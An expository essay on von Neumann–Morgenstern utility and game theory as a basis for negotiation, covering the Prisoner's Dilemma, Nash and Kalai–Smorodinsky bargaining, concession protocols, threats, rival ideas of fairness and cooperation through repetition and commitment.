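# Von Neumann–Morgenstern Game Theory as a Basis for Negotiation, and Why It Has Trouble Representing Cooperation

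## Utilities, games and the problem of cooperation

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose outcome depends on the choices of more than one agent. An agent may be a person, a firm, a state or a computer program. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the field its modern form in 1944, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, and most formal work on negotiation still uses their account of what an agent wants and how it chooses. In that account, each agent has fixed preferences that can be represented on a numerical scale, and it chooses the action with the highest average value on that scale.

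Computer scientists adopted this account when they began designing programs that act and bargain for someone. Parsons and Wooldridge, in *An Introduction to Game Theory and Decision Theory*, explained it to researchers who build such agents, many of whom were already using game theory to analyse negotiation and coordination. They assumed that an agent has the preferences of its user or owner, and did not address where those preferences come from. Critics have since argued that the approach describes competition well and cooperation badly. Judging that criticism requires some knowledge of the theory, starting with utilities.

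### Utility

Von Neumann and Morgenstern (VNM for short) start from choices between lotteries. A lottery is any prospect that yields one of several outcomes with known probabilities, so a sure thing counts as a lottery too. Four axioms, in the usual modern statement, define consistent preferences over lotteries:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
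- Transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
- Independence: mixing the same third lottery into two options, with the same probability, does not change which of the two the agent prefers.

By the VNM theorem, if an agent's preferences satisfy these four axioms, there is a utility function u, which assigns a number to each outcome, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. For a lottery that yields outcomes x₁ to xₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the expected utility is p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ). Conversely, any agent that maximises expected utility obeys the axioms.

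Under the theorem, A gets a higher utility than B because the agent prefers A. Luce and Raiffa (1957), in *Games and Decisions*, an early survey of game theory, warn against treating the utility as the reason for the preference. They also doubt that the axioms always hold. Most people prefer a dollar to a cent and a cent to death. Continuity then requires that some gamble between a dollar and death be as good as a cent, but not everyone would agree that such a gamble exists. Critics also object to the independence axiom, and their objections matter most when two agents try to act as one.

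Suppose a buyer most wants to get a flat at a low price, would settle for a high price, and least wants to lose it. The low price can be given a utility of 1 and losing the flat a utility of 0. The utility of the high price then depends on which gamble between those two outcomes the buyer finds exactly as good as paying the high price for certain. If that gamble has a 60 percent chance of the low price, the high price has a utility of 0.6. The buyer should therefore choose the certain high price over an even chance of getting the low price or losing the flat, which has a utility of only 0.5.

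If we multiply every number by 10 and add 5, the three outcomes become 15, 11 and 5, the even gamble is worth 10, and the buyer still turns it down. Any positive affine transformation, which multiplies by a positive number and then adds a constant, leaves every choice unchanged, and the theorem determines utility only up to such a transformation. Other transformations can change choices even if they keep the outcomes in the same order. Squaring the original numbers gives 1, 0.36 and 0, and a buyer with those utilities would take the gamble.

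The scale's zero and unit are therefore arbitrary, and the arbitrary unit causes trouble as soon as there are two agents. The theorem doesn't link one agent's unit to another's, so, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* puts it, we cannot assume that a utility of 10 for Alice equals a utility of 10 for Bob. Luce and Raiffa compare this to two people in separate places whose measuring sticks are marked in different units. If one sent the other the plan of an object, the other could build it to the right shape but probably to the wrong size. If they met, they could compare their units by measuring the same hand, but there seems to be no such common object for utility. One proposal gives every agent 1 for its best outcome and 0 for its worst, but in a one-dollar bet between a rich man and a poor man, this would implausibly make the dollar equally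 important to both.

### Games and equilibrium

In its simplest form, a game consists of a set of agents, a set of strategies for each, and a payoff to each agent for every combination of strategies. The payoffs are VNM utilities. By default, theorists assume that the agents know all the payoffs and choose at the same time.

An agent's strategy is a best response if no other strategy would bring it a higher expected payoff, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which every agent's strategy is a best response to the rest, so no agent gains by changing its strategy alone. Such a combination is stable, but its outcome may be poor. Economists commonly judge outcomes by Pareto optimality. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no available alternative would make one agent better off without making another worse off. Because this test uses each agent's scale separately,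 it works even though the scales have no common unit.

The Prisoner's Dilemma is the best-known case in which the stable outcome is not Pareto optimal. In the traditional story, two suspects in separate cells each decide whether to confess. In the version used here, called the dilemma game, two agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect. The table lists Row's payoff first.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
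|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Row does better to defect in both cases, and so does Column, because the game is symmetric. Mutual defection is thus the only Nash equilibrium, and it gives each agent 1, although each would get 3 if both cooperated. It is also the only one of the four outcomes that is not Pareto optimal.

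Talking beforehand does not help by itself, because each agent gains by breaking a promise to cooperate, whether or not the other keeps its own. Taking turns does not help either. If Row moves first and cooperates, Column still defects to get 5 instead of 3. Row can foresee this, so it defects too.

Luce and Raiffa reject the common explanation that selfishness causes this result, since the payoffs should already include any ethical concerns the agents have. They admit that they would defect themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* makes the same point with two saints, one of whom wants to feed the children of Calcutta and the other the children of Bogotá. An aid agency will give the most if both name the same city, less if each names the other's city, and least if each names her own. Neither saint cares much about herself, but they are still in a Prisoner's Dilemma.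 Larger groups can face the same problem. One wheat farmer's harvest hardly affects the price, so each farmer does best by producing as much as possible, and all of them earn less than if all had held back. Luce and Raiffa comment, "There should be a law against such games!" and note that governments do sometimes pass one.

In the second game, the standards game, two agents (such as firms), Row and Column, each adopt technical standard A or B. Both want to match, but Row would rather match on A and Column on B.

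| | Column chooses A | Column chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Row chooses A | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Row chooses B | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Both matches are Nash equilibria, since an agent that switched alone would get 0, and both are Pareto optimal. In a third equilibrium, the agents choose at random, with Row picking A with probability 3/5 and Column picking A with probability 2/5. Row then expects 3 × 2/5 = 1.2 from A and 2 × 3/5 = 1.2 from B, so it has no reason to prefer either, and the same is true for Column. This equilibrium is worse for both agents than either match, because they fail to match 52 percent of the time. Each expects only 1.2, while matching on the other's favourite would give it 2.

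Nash equilibrium does not determine which match the agents should aim for. Luce and Raiffa, who call this type of game the "battle of the sexes", follow a player through several attempts to find an answer. Row might accommodate Column by choosing B, but if Column reasons the same way and chooses A, both get nothing. Row might instead play safe by choosing A with probability 2/5, which guarantees an expected payoff of 1.2 whatever Column does. Column can guarantee the same by choosing A with probability 3/5. But if Row expects Column to play safe, A is worth 1.8 to Row and B only 0.8, so Row should switch to A. Column has a matching reason to switch to B, and if both switch, they get nothing.

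Comparing total payoffs is no way to choose between the two matches, because the totals depend on how each agent's utilities are scaled. Both totals in the table are 5, but multiplying Column's payoffs by 10, which changes none of Column's preferences, gives B the larger total, 32 to 23. Multiplying Row's instead gives A the larger total by the same margin. A coin toss is more useful if the agents can talk first. They can agree that both will choose A on heads and B on tails, which gives each an expected payoff of 2.5. Once the coin has landed, neither gains by ignoring it. Agents who randomise separately can never reach this result.

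The problem remains even when both agents prefer the same outcome. Suppose both get 10 if they match on A, 1 if they match on B, and still nothing if they mismatch. Matching on B is still an equilibrium, because an agent that expects the other to choose B does best to choose B too. Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, conclude that standard game theory cannot explain why players choose the outcome that is best for all of them.

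### Coalitions and binding agreements

Cooperative game theory, a branch of the subject, offers a partial remedy. Luce and Raiffa define a game as cooperative if the players can communicate freely beforehand and make binding agreements. In the dilemma game this is enough, because both agents would sign a contract to cooperate and collect 3 each. In the standards game a contract would prevent a mismatch, but the agents would still have to decide whose standard to write into it. Bargaining theory, which Nash also helped to found, adds principles for settling such disputes.

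With three or more agents, theorists also study which coalitions will form and how their members will share the proceeds. They usually begin with the total that each coalition can secure for itself, and assume that payoffs can pass between members like money. They then require that no agent get less than it could secure alone. They also require that all the agents together leave nothing unclaimed, a condition that Luce and Raiffa call group rationality. A stricter version extends this condition to every coalition, so that no subgroup could do better by breaking away. The divisions that meet this stricter condition form the core of the game.

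In some games the core is empty. For example, suppose three agents have one unit to share, and any two of them can seize the whole. If the first and second agree to take half each, the third gets nothing, so it can offer the second three quarters and keep a quarter. The first agent, now left out, can then make a new offer. Under every division, some pair has a reason to defect.

The agents in this story make and break agreements, but each looks only at its own share. The engineer Wynn Stirling, in *Conditional Game Theory* (2011), objects more generally that an agent joins a coalition solely for its own benefit, without considering the benefit of the group as a group. Luce and Raiffa had already conceded that group rationality is not a postulate of the model and does not seem to follow from individual rationality. Agents may all see that better outcomes exist but reach none of them because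 they disagree about which one to choose.

### Deference, compromise and the complaint

In everyday use, "cooperation" covers several things that a model may or may not be able to represent. One is deference to another agent's interests, which Row would show in the standards game by choosing B because Column wants B. Another is deference to another agent's judgement, which Row would show by choosing B because Column knows more about which standard will work. This requires only that Row believe Column is better informed, not that Row care about Column. A third is compromise, in which each side accepts less than the best it could have hoped for. Mutual cooperation in the dilemma game is a compromise because each agent gets 3 when it might have hoped for 5. The coin toss in the standards game is also a compromise, since without it one agent has to give way entirely.

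An agent can defer to another's interests for more than one reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Amartya Sen suggested in 1977 that describing a person takes three rankings. The first covers narrow self-interest. The second allows for sympathy, as when another's suffering is painful to watch. The third covers commitments, which may require the person to act even against self-interest that includes sympathy. The payoff tables above give each agent only one ranking and do not record its motives. If Row chooses B, the standard explanation is that Row expected Column to choose B. An observer could not tell from the table whether Row was being considerate, trusting Column's expertise or giving in to a stubborn opponent.

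Stirling accepts conventional game theory for markets and other contests, but argues that two of its assumptions together make it a poor basis for cooperation, compromise and unselfishness. The first is that utilities are categorical, meaning that each agent's preferences are complete before the game begins and do not depend on what the others prefer. The second is individual rationality, by which each agent maximises its own expected utility regardless of the effect on others. Stirling considers the problem more serious in engineering than in economics. An economist's model only approximates people, who have social ties whether or not the model includes them, but a designer's model determines how a machine behaves, so the machine will lack any social tie the model omits. In support, Stirling quotes Luce and Raiffa's 1957 remark that the theory of games is partly a theory of society, yet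 "does not include any sociological assumptions". They doubted that anyone could derive a sociology from individual rationality alone.

Luce and Raiffa made a narrower objection, that the theory of coalitions leaves out the limits real groups face on who will join or abandon whom. The VNM axioms do not restrict what an agent may care about, as the two saints show, so Stirling goes too far in holding that categorical utilities are compatible only with self-interested rationality. A weaker complaint is still valid, because if Row is to care about Column, someone has to decide how much before the game begins and write the answer into Row's payoffs. Stirling observes that behavioural economists do this when they add a fairness term to a utility function and then solve the game in the usual way.

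We should therefore ask what any model of negotiation can express about deference and compromise, and what someone must assume or supply by hand before it does so. The second question is easy to overlook. If we subtract 3 from every payoff that an agent gets by defecting in the dilemma game, cooperation becomes the better choice whatever the other agent does, since 3 beats 2 and 0 beats −2. But the 3 could stand for a fine, a guilty conscience or a programmer's instruction, which require very different arrangements in the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on game theory objects that solutions that alter the payoffs without saying so change the subject and leave the original game unsolved.

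## Two self-interested negotiators divide a gain

Bargaining theory takes the agents' payoffs as given, allows binding agreements, and studies which agreement two self-interested agents would reach. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) assumed that both agents are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences, which VNM utilities represent.

### Nash's solution

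A bargaining problem has two parts. One is the set of payoff pairs the agents could reach by agreement, including agreements to hold a lottery. The other is the disagreement point, the pair of payoffs they receive if negotiation fails. Either agent can end the negotiation by refusing to agree, so neither will accept less than its disagreement payoff. Bargaining theorists call this condition individual rationality, but Stirling uses the phrase differently.

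Nash did not try to describe the haggling. Instead, Nash listed conditions that a reasonable agreement should meet:

- Pareto optimality: the agents choose a Pareto optimal agreement.
- Symmetry: if the problem looks the same from both sides, both agents get the same payoff.
- Scale invariance: changing the zero or the unit of one agent's utility does not change the agreement.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if the agents would choose an agreement from a large set, they would also choose it from any smaller set that still contains it.

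Only one rule meets all four. If an agreement gives the agents u₁ and u₂, and disagreement gives them d₁ and d₂, they choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains, (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂).

The proof starts by choosing each agent's zero and unit of utility so that disagreement is worth 0 to both and the agreement with the largest product of payoffs is worth 1 to both. No available agreement can then have payoffs that add up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery with a small chance of that agreement and payoffs of 1 each otherwise would have a product above 1, the maximum. All the available agreements therefore fit inside a larger, symmetric set of payoff pairs with totals of at most 2. Pareto optimality and symmetry require payoffs of 1 and 1 in that larger set. Independence then requires the same payoffs in the original set, and scale invariance means the answer still holds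 in the original units.

In the dilemma game, agents who fail to agree will both defect, so the disagreement point is (1, 1). Mutual cooperation gives each agent 3, a gain of 2, so the product of their gains is 4. Neither agent would agree to be exploited, because it would get 0 instead of 1. The agents could toss a coin to decide who exploits whom, but each would then expect 2.5, a gain of 1.5, and the product would be only 2.25. Nash's solution is therefore mutual cooperation.

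In the standards game, the disagreement point is (0, 0). If the firms agree on a lottery that picks A with probability p, Row expects 2 + p and Column expects 3 − p. The product (2 + p)(3 − p) is largest when p is 1/2, where it equals 6.25, compared with 6 for either standard alone. The solution is therefore to flip a fair coin, which gives each firm an expected payoff of 2.5. Nash noted that a fair bargain might be an agreement to decide by chance who gains.

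Multiplying Column's payoffs by 10 makes every product ten times larger and leaves the coin fair. Nash's solution avoids the problem of comparing totals, but only by ignoring how much each agent cares. In one of Nash's examples, Bill and Jack barter goods such as a book, a pen and a knife, and the solution gives Bill a gain of 12 and Jack a gain of 5, although we cannot compare their gains.

The solution also depends only on a negotiation's payoffs. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, points out that two negotiations with the same possible payoffs and the same disagreement point must have the same solution, however different they are in other ways. A promise, a need or a prior claim can matter only by changing the payoffs. If one side is the stronger bargainer, the modeller can drop the symmetry axiom and raise each side's gain to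 a power, or weight, that represents its bargaining strength, but the theory does not supply these weights. In the standards game, weights of 0.55 for Row and 0.45 for Column are enough to raise the chance of A from 50 to 75 percent.

### Best hopes and attitudes to risk

The independence axiom is the most controversial of the four. Suppose a regulator bans any agreement under which the two firms would choose B more than half the time. The firms can still agree to flip a fair coin, so Nash's solution stays the same. But Column's best possible payoff has fallen from 3 to 2.5, while Row's is still 3, and that might be a reason for the solution to change.

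Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced one of the four axioms, independence, with monotonicity and derived a different solution. Monotonicity roughly means that if the options improve so that Column could get more at every payoff Row might demand, Column should not end up with less. Their solution gives both agents the same fraction of the distance from the disagreement point to their best hope. An agent's best hope is the most it could get from any agreement that the other would not reject.

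In the two original games, this again yields mutual cooperation and the fair coin. But under the regulator's ban, the firms would choose A with probability of about 0.73. Row would get 2.73 out of a possible 3 and Column 2.27 out of a possible 2.5, which is 91 percent in both cases. This solution fits the everyday idea of a compromise better than Nash's does, because it compares what each side gets with the best it could have hoped for.

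The two solutions also differ in how they treat risk. Kıbrıs gives the example of a country that wants to join the European Union and must agree on the tariff t, from 0 to 1, that it will charge on the Union's goods. Both sides get 0 if the talks fail. If the Union's utility is 1 − t and the candidate's is t, Nash's solution is a tariff of 1/2. If the candidate is instead risk-averse, with a utility of √t, the solution falls to 1/3.

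Lowering the tariff from 1/2 to 1/3 raises the Union's utility from 0.5 to 0.67, an increase of a third, and lowers the candidate's from 0.71 to 0.58, a decrease of less than a fifth. Under Nash's rule, a change is an improvement if it raises one side's gain by a larger factor than it lowers the other's, so the candidate ends up with less. A risk-averse party gets most of its utility from having any deal at all, so the rule gives it a smaller share. If the candidate is cautious because it is poor, its poverty reduces its share of the gain.

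*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) presents the same numbers as the division of a pie. The risk-averse agent gets 33 percent of the pie under Nash's solution and 38 percent under Kalai and Smorodinsky's, less than half in both cases.

### Making and answering offers

In an early version of *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1950) described two ways to reach a solution. One starts from axioms, and the other models the negotiation itself as a game in which each agent pursues its own interests.

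Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model takes the second route. Two agents take turns proposing how to split a pie. If the responder rejects an offer, it makes the next one, but the delay multiplies the pie's value to both agents by δ, a number between 0 and 1. Let s be the share a proposer can get. A responder who rejects an offer becomes the proposer one round later, which is worth δs to it now. The proposer therefore offers δs and keeps the rest, so s = 1 − δs, which gives s = 1/(1 + δ). Garrido-Merchán calculates that the proposer gets 67 percent if δ is 0.5, 53 percent if it is 0.9 and 50.25 percent if it is 0.99. When delay shrinks the pie only slightly, the advantage of going first almost disappears and the split approaches Nash's solution.

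In Rubinstein's model the responder accepts the first offer, so nobody haggles. The monotonic concession protocol is closer to ordinary bargaining. *Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation* (Endriss, 2006) describes it as a textbook example for automated agents. In each round, both agents make a proposal at the same time. After the first round, each agent must either offer something better for the other side or repeat its last proposal. They reach agreement when one agent likes the other's proposal at least as much as its own. If both repeat their last proposals in the same round, the negotiation fails and both get 0.

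The economist Frederik Zeuthen proposed a rule for deciding who should concede. Each agent calculates its willingness to risk conflict:

(utility of its own proposal − utility of the other's proposal) ÷ utility of its own proposal

The agent with the lower figure concedes just enough that the other must concede next. If the figures are equal, both concede. John Harsanyi, another economist, later showed that the figure is the highest risk of breakdown at which it is still worthwhile for an agent to hold out for its own proposal rather than accept the other's for certain. So the agent that concedes is the one with more to lose from breakdown, relative to what it could gain by holding out.

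We can apply the rule to the tariff negotiation with the risk-averse candidate, allowing only tariffs in steps of 10 percent. Suppose the Union opens at 20 percent and the candidate at 60 percent.

| | Union proposes | Candidate proposes | Union's willingness to risk conflict | Candidate's willingness | Who concedes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | 20% | 60% | 0.50 | 0.42 | Candidate |
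| Round 1 | 20% | 40% | 0.25 | 0.29 | Union |
| Round 2 | 30% | 40% | 0.14 | 0.13 | Candidate |
| Round 3 | 30% | 30% | | | Agreement |

At the start, the Union would get 0.8 from its own proposal and 0.4 from the candidate's, so it will hold out unless the risk of breakdown exceeds 50 percent. The candidate will accept a risk of only 42 percent, so it concedes. It has to lower its proposed tariff to 40 percent, because at 50 percent it would have to concede again. After two more concessions they meet at 30 percent, the closest available tariff to Nash's solution of one third. A little algebra shows that the agent less willing to risk conflict is always the one whose proposal has the smaller product of utilities, so each concession raises the product, which Nash's solution maximizes.

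Rasmusen, an economist at Indiana University, builds a different bargaining model on a similar intuition, that whoever has the bigger share loses more if talks break down and so has less reason to be tough.

Zeuthen's rule has a weakness when both sides are equally willing to risk conflict. Suppose the firms in the standards game can propose only A or B. Row proposes A, Column proposes B, and each has a willingness to risk conflict of 1/3, so under the rule both should concede. If they do, each proposes the other's favourite, and a coin toss decides between the two proposals, giving each firm an expected 2.5. But if Row expects Column to concede, Row can get 3 by standing firm. If both stand firm, they get nothing. Endriss explains that the agents can restore stability by choosing at random whether to concede, though some negotiations will then fail. Here each firm would concede with a probability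 of 0.8 and expect 2.4, and the talks would fail 4 percent of the time.

### When compromise becomes rational

In *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*, Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996) used Nash's product to design negotiation rules for machines whose owners have different aims. They assumed that the machines maximise expected utility, keep their public commitments and cannot pay each other. They also assumed that the designers can convert the machines' utilities into common units, although VNM theory provides no way to do this.

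Many of Zlotkin and Rosenschein's examples involve two agents, which we can picture as robots, moving blocks between slots on a table. Picking up or putting down a block has a cost of 1. They first defined a robot's utility from a deal as the cost of reaching its goal alone minus its expected cost under the deal. This definition works well in what they call a cooperative encounter. Suppose each robot wants its block in the slot where the other's block now stands. Alone, a robot would need four operations, because it would have to clear the slot first. Together, the robots can lift both blocks at once and put each in its new place, using two operations each, so each gains 2 from the other's presence.

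In a compromise encounter, each robot would rather be alone. Suppose each wants its block in the other's slot, resting on another block rather than on the table. Alone, a robot could put its block on top of the other's in two operations. To satisfy both, the robots must bring in two spare blocks as bases. This takes eight operations, which they can split into a role of six and a role of two. Since acting alone would have taken them only four operations in total, at least one robot must lose under the first definition of utility. They would therefore refuse every deal, and neither would reach its goal.

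Zlotkin and Rosenschein therefore changed the definition, replacing the work of acting alone with the goal's worth, which is the most work the robot would do to reach it. If the goal is worth 3 to the first robot and 6 to the second, a plan that takes 8 units of work leaves a surplus of 1. Maximising the product of their gains gives each robot half of the surplus. They split it with a lottery that gives the first robot the easy role with probability 7/8, so the first robot expects to do 2.5 units of work and the second 5.5. Because the robot that cares more about its goal does more of the work, both have a reason to pretend they care less than they do.

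In a conflict encounter, no deal can satisfy both robots. For example, each may want its own block on top of the other's. They can toss a coin to decide who gets its way, and the product of their expected utilities is largest when the coin is fair, however much more one goal is worth than the other. The robot with less at stake therefore doesn't give way to the other, even when their utilities are in common units.

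Robots with conflicting goals can still help each other achieve part of them. In one example, two robots want the same pair of blocks swapped but disagree about where a third block should go. Each robot values its full goal at 8, but reaching it alone would cost 10. If they first do the swap together, at a cost of 2 each, and then toss a coin over the third block, the winner needs only two more operations to reach its goal, and each robot's expected gain is 1.

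Under the first definition, based on acting alone, the robots compared a deal with a world in which the other robot did not exist. Under the second, based on worth, they compared it with leaving the goal unmet, which is what would happen without a deal. The robots were no more considerate than before, but compromise became rational because the fallback was worse than the first definition had implied.

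### Fallbacks and threats

The result of a negotiation can depend heavily on the disagreement point. Suppose that in the standards game Row could earn 1 without an agreement, perhaps from a few loyal customers, while Column would still get 0. The firms would then maximise (1 + p)(3 − p), which is largest when p is 1, so they would choose A for certain instead of tossing a fair coin.

Row can achieve the same by making Column's fallback worse. If Row could reduce Column's payoff from a breakdown to −1 while keeping its own at 0, the disagreement point would be (0, −1) and the solution would again be A for certain. Nash's first paper ruled this out by assuming that neither side could affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. That assumption fails even in the dilemma game, where a defector leaves a cooperator with nothing. The published version of *Two-Person Cooperative Games*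 (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to situations in which threats can play a role, but still assumed that the agents can enforce any agreement they make.

Carrying out a threat usually hurts the threatener too. If punishing Column also lowered Row's payoff by 1, the disagreement point would be (−1, −1), and the solution would go back to a fair coin. Column might also doubt that Row would go through with it. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, the reprint of a 1959 lecture, argues that threats are inherently implausible because carrying one out is generally irrational or harmful to the threatener, so the threatener's main problem is to make the victim believe the threat.

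A fallback can also change while the parties are talking. Someone whose business partner threatens violence may go to the police when they would otherwise have gone home. Both sides' payoffs from failure now depend on what they did during the talks, so there is no fixed disagreement point from which to measure their gains. A fallback stays fixed only if something protects it, such as a home to return to, a law against violence, or a norm that people mind their own business. States at war often lack such protection because they may be fighting over their boundaries. Utility functions alone do not specify which protections exist, so anyone who applies Nash's formula has to decide this first, and that decision may settle much of the outcome.

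### Rival ideas of fairness

Even with a fixed disagreement point, the parties may disagree about what is fair. Nalebuff (2019) observes that when two ways of looking at a problem give different answers, each side picks the one that favours it. Nalebuff's company had to split a $5 million saving on ingredients with a partner 2,000 times its size, whose buying power made the saving possible.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, proposed a rule for such cases in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. In his example, two programs can read each other's source code and can therefore make reliable agreements. They play four rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as the dilemma game, except that mutual defection pays 2. If they always defect, each gets 8. If they always cooperate, each gets 12, which the first program considers fair.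 The second program offers to cooperate in only three rounds while the first cooperates in all four, which would give the first 9 and the second 14. Yudkowsky argues that the first program should refuse, even though 9 is more than 8, because if it were willing to accept, any program that could read its code would offer it nothing better.

An honest disagreement is harder to handle. Suppose the second program sincerely believes that (11, 13) is the fair result. If the first accepts, it rewards others for exaggerating what they deserve, but if it refuses, both get only 8. Under Yudkowsky's rule, the first program should accept a bargain it considers unfair only if the second gets less than it would have under the fair one. (10, 11) passes this test. The second program gets 11 but could have had 12 by agreeing to the first program's terms, so it gains nothing by holding out. By the second program's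 standards, the first gains nothing either, since it gets 10 and could have had 11. Both still get more than 8.

Stuart Armstrong, replying to Yudkowsky, suggested giving each side what the other considers fair for it. Here that would give (11, 12), which is better for both than (10, 11). But an agent's payoff would then not depend on its own idea of fairness, and other commenters objected that it could cut the other's share, or threaten to, without reducing its own. Yudkowsky's rule avoids this by making unfair claims reduce the claimant's payoff, but the resulting agreement leaves both sides with less than they could have had. Yudkowsky acknowledges that the rule also takes each agent's idea of a fair result as given.

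### Deals that both sides could improve

Pareto optimality is the first of Nash's axioms, but real negotiators often violate it. Kersten and Noronha (1997), in *Rational Agents, Contract Curves, and Inefficient Compromises Report*, cite an experiment in which only 10 percent of 90 pairs reached an efficient (Pareto optimal) compromise. In another experiment, students who had settled on an inefficient deal refused to exchange it for an efficient one. Kersten and Noronha argue that such behaviour can be rational, and illustrate this with a stylised case based partly on conversations with a trade union negotiator.

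A union and a management are negotiating a salary and the number of widgets workers must produce to earn a bonus. The union opens with $7,000 and 1,200 widgets, and the management with $3,400 and 5,100. A decision analyst works out which offers the union likes equally well and warns against its next planned offer, $5,200 and 1,800 widgets, because it could lead to an inefficient result. The union's senior negotiator makes the offer anyway, because it is a concession the union can point to later and it leaves room for further offers that the management will like better but that are little or no worse for the union. The two sides move closer and settle on $4,700 and 3,300 widgets, roughly halfway between their last offers.

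The analyst then finds an alternative that both sides prefer, but they keep the deal they have. Management cannot say exactly how many widgets a dollar of salary is worth to it, so it does not trust a calculation that depends on that figure. Kersten and Noronha add that reopening the talks could put the whole agreement at risk. The negotiators may also gain more by spending their time on other problems than by improving a finished contract.

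A defender of the standard theory could reply that the deal is inefficient only because the analyst left these things out of the utility functions. Kersten and Noronha accept in principle that rational agents would reach efficient compromises if utility covered time, risk, reputation and everything else that matters to the parties. But they know of no realistic way to construct such a function, especially when some of what matters emerges only during the talks. Their case therefore shows that the axiom gives little guidance to negotiators who cannot write down all their preferences in advance, though it does not refute the axiom.

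The union and the management, the firms that toss a coin, and the robots that share the extra work all accept less than they had hoped for. In the standard theory, they do so only because they would lose more if negotiations broke down than they lose by conceding. If Row could get 3 without an agreement, it would accept only A, however much Column wanted B.

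## Cooperation through repetition and binding commitment

The bargaining models assume that someone will enforce whatever the agents agree. Without enforcement, two utility maximisers in the dilemma game both defect. Stirling concludes that the theory describes the agents badly, but a defender can reply that the game is unusual because the agents meet once, choose at the same time and cannot make binding commitments. If we change one of these conditions but keep the utilities the same, the agents may cooperate.

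### Repeating the game

Suppose Row and Column play the dilemma game repeatedly, with no final round, and each sees the other's past moves. Each agent multiplies next round's payoff by a discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, the payoff after that by δ², and so on. The factor can represent impatience or the chance that there will be another round.

Both agents adopt a strategy called grim trigger: cooperate until the other defects, then defect forever. If Row keeps cooperating, it gets 3 in every round, which is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ). If it defects, it gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

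3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. If δ is 0.8, for example, cooperation is worth 15 and defection 9. The threat of permanent retaliation is credible because mutual defection is an equilibrium of the single game, so once each agent expects the other to defect, neither gains by cooperating.

Milder retaliation requires more patience. Tit-for-tat, which did well in the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, cooperates at first and then copies the other agent's last move. Against it, Row could defect in every other round and get 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. Row gains from this unless δ is at least 2/3.

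Repetition would not sustain cooperation if both agents knew which round was the last. If that is round 100, they will defect in it, because neither can respond in a later round. Their moves in round 99 then cannot affect round 100, so they defect in round 99 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Even with no final round, mutual cooperation is only one of many equilibria. Game theorists call this result the folk theorem because they knew it by the 1950s, before anyone had published a proof. Roughly, sufficiently patient agents can sustain any average payoffs that some pattern of play would produce, as long as each agent gets more than the minimum the others could force on it. In the dilemma game that minimum is 1, because an agent can always get at least 1 by defecting.

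Some of the equilibria are very unequal. Suppose Column cooperates in every round while Row alternates between cooperating and defecting. Row averages 4 and Column 1.5. If either deviates, both defect forever and get 1 each. With a discount factor of 0.85 or more, Column does best to comply. Other patterns can give Row any average between 1 and about 4.3, and permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium. The folk theorem shows that cooperation is possible, but the agents still have to settle on one equilibrium, which is again a bargaining problem.

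In the standards game, repetition lets both firms choose A in one round and B in the next. Each averages 2.5, as it would if a fair coin picked the standard, and they need no threats because matching on either standard is already an equilibrium. But both choosing A in every round is just as stable.

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, tested how repetition affects cooperation in six language models, which they told to maximise their own points in four social dilemmas. Scores ran from 0 percent, if everyone defected, to 100 percent, if everyone cooperated. The models averaged 7 percent when they played each game once, and 59 percent when the same players met repeatedly, with an 80 percent chance of another round each time. The average was only 23 to 32 percent when partners changed every round and each player saw a record of its new partner's past. The models mostly justified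 their choices by their own interests.

Two forms of commitment worked better than repetition. The average was 70 percent when players could hand their decision to a mediator with a published plan, and 80 percent when they could sign contracts that made payments depend on their actions. Tewolde and colleagues also proved that repetition, mediation and contracts can each sustain any outcome that all players prefer to some equilibrium of the original game, but universal defection remains an equilibrium under all three.

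### A disposition to keep agreements

Strangers who meet once and have no court or mediator need some other reason to trust each other. In *Morals by agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier looked for that reason in how each agent is disposed to choose. A straightforward maximiser always chooses the act with the highest expected utility. A constrained maximiser keeps a fair bargain with anyone it expects to do the same, and otherwise acts like a straightforward maximiser. Gauthier judges fairness by the proportion of the possible gain that each party receives, much as Kalai and Smorodinsky do.

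Whether this disposition benefits an agent depends on how well agents can read each other. Suppose Column is a constrained maximiser, and each agent independently has a probability p of reading the other's disposition correctly. If Row is also a constrained maximiser, it expects 1 + 3p − p² from the dilemma game. If Row is a straightforward maximiser, it always defects and expects 5 − 4p, because Column cooperates only when it misreads Row. Row therefore does better as a constrained maximiser when p is above about 0.63. For example, when p is 0.9, Row expects 2.89 as a constrained maximiser and 1.4 as a straightforward one, while at 0.5 it expects 2.25 and 3.

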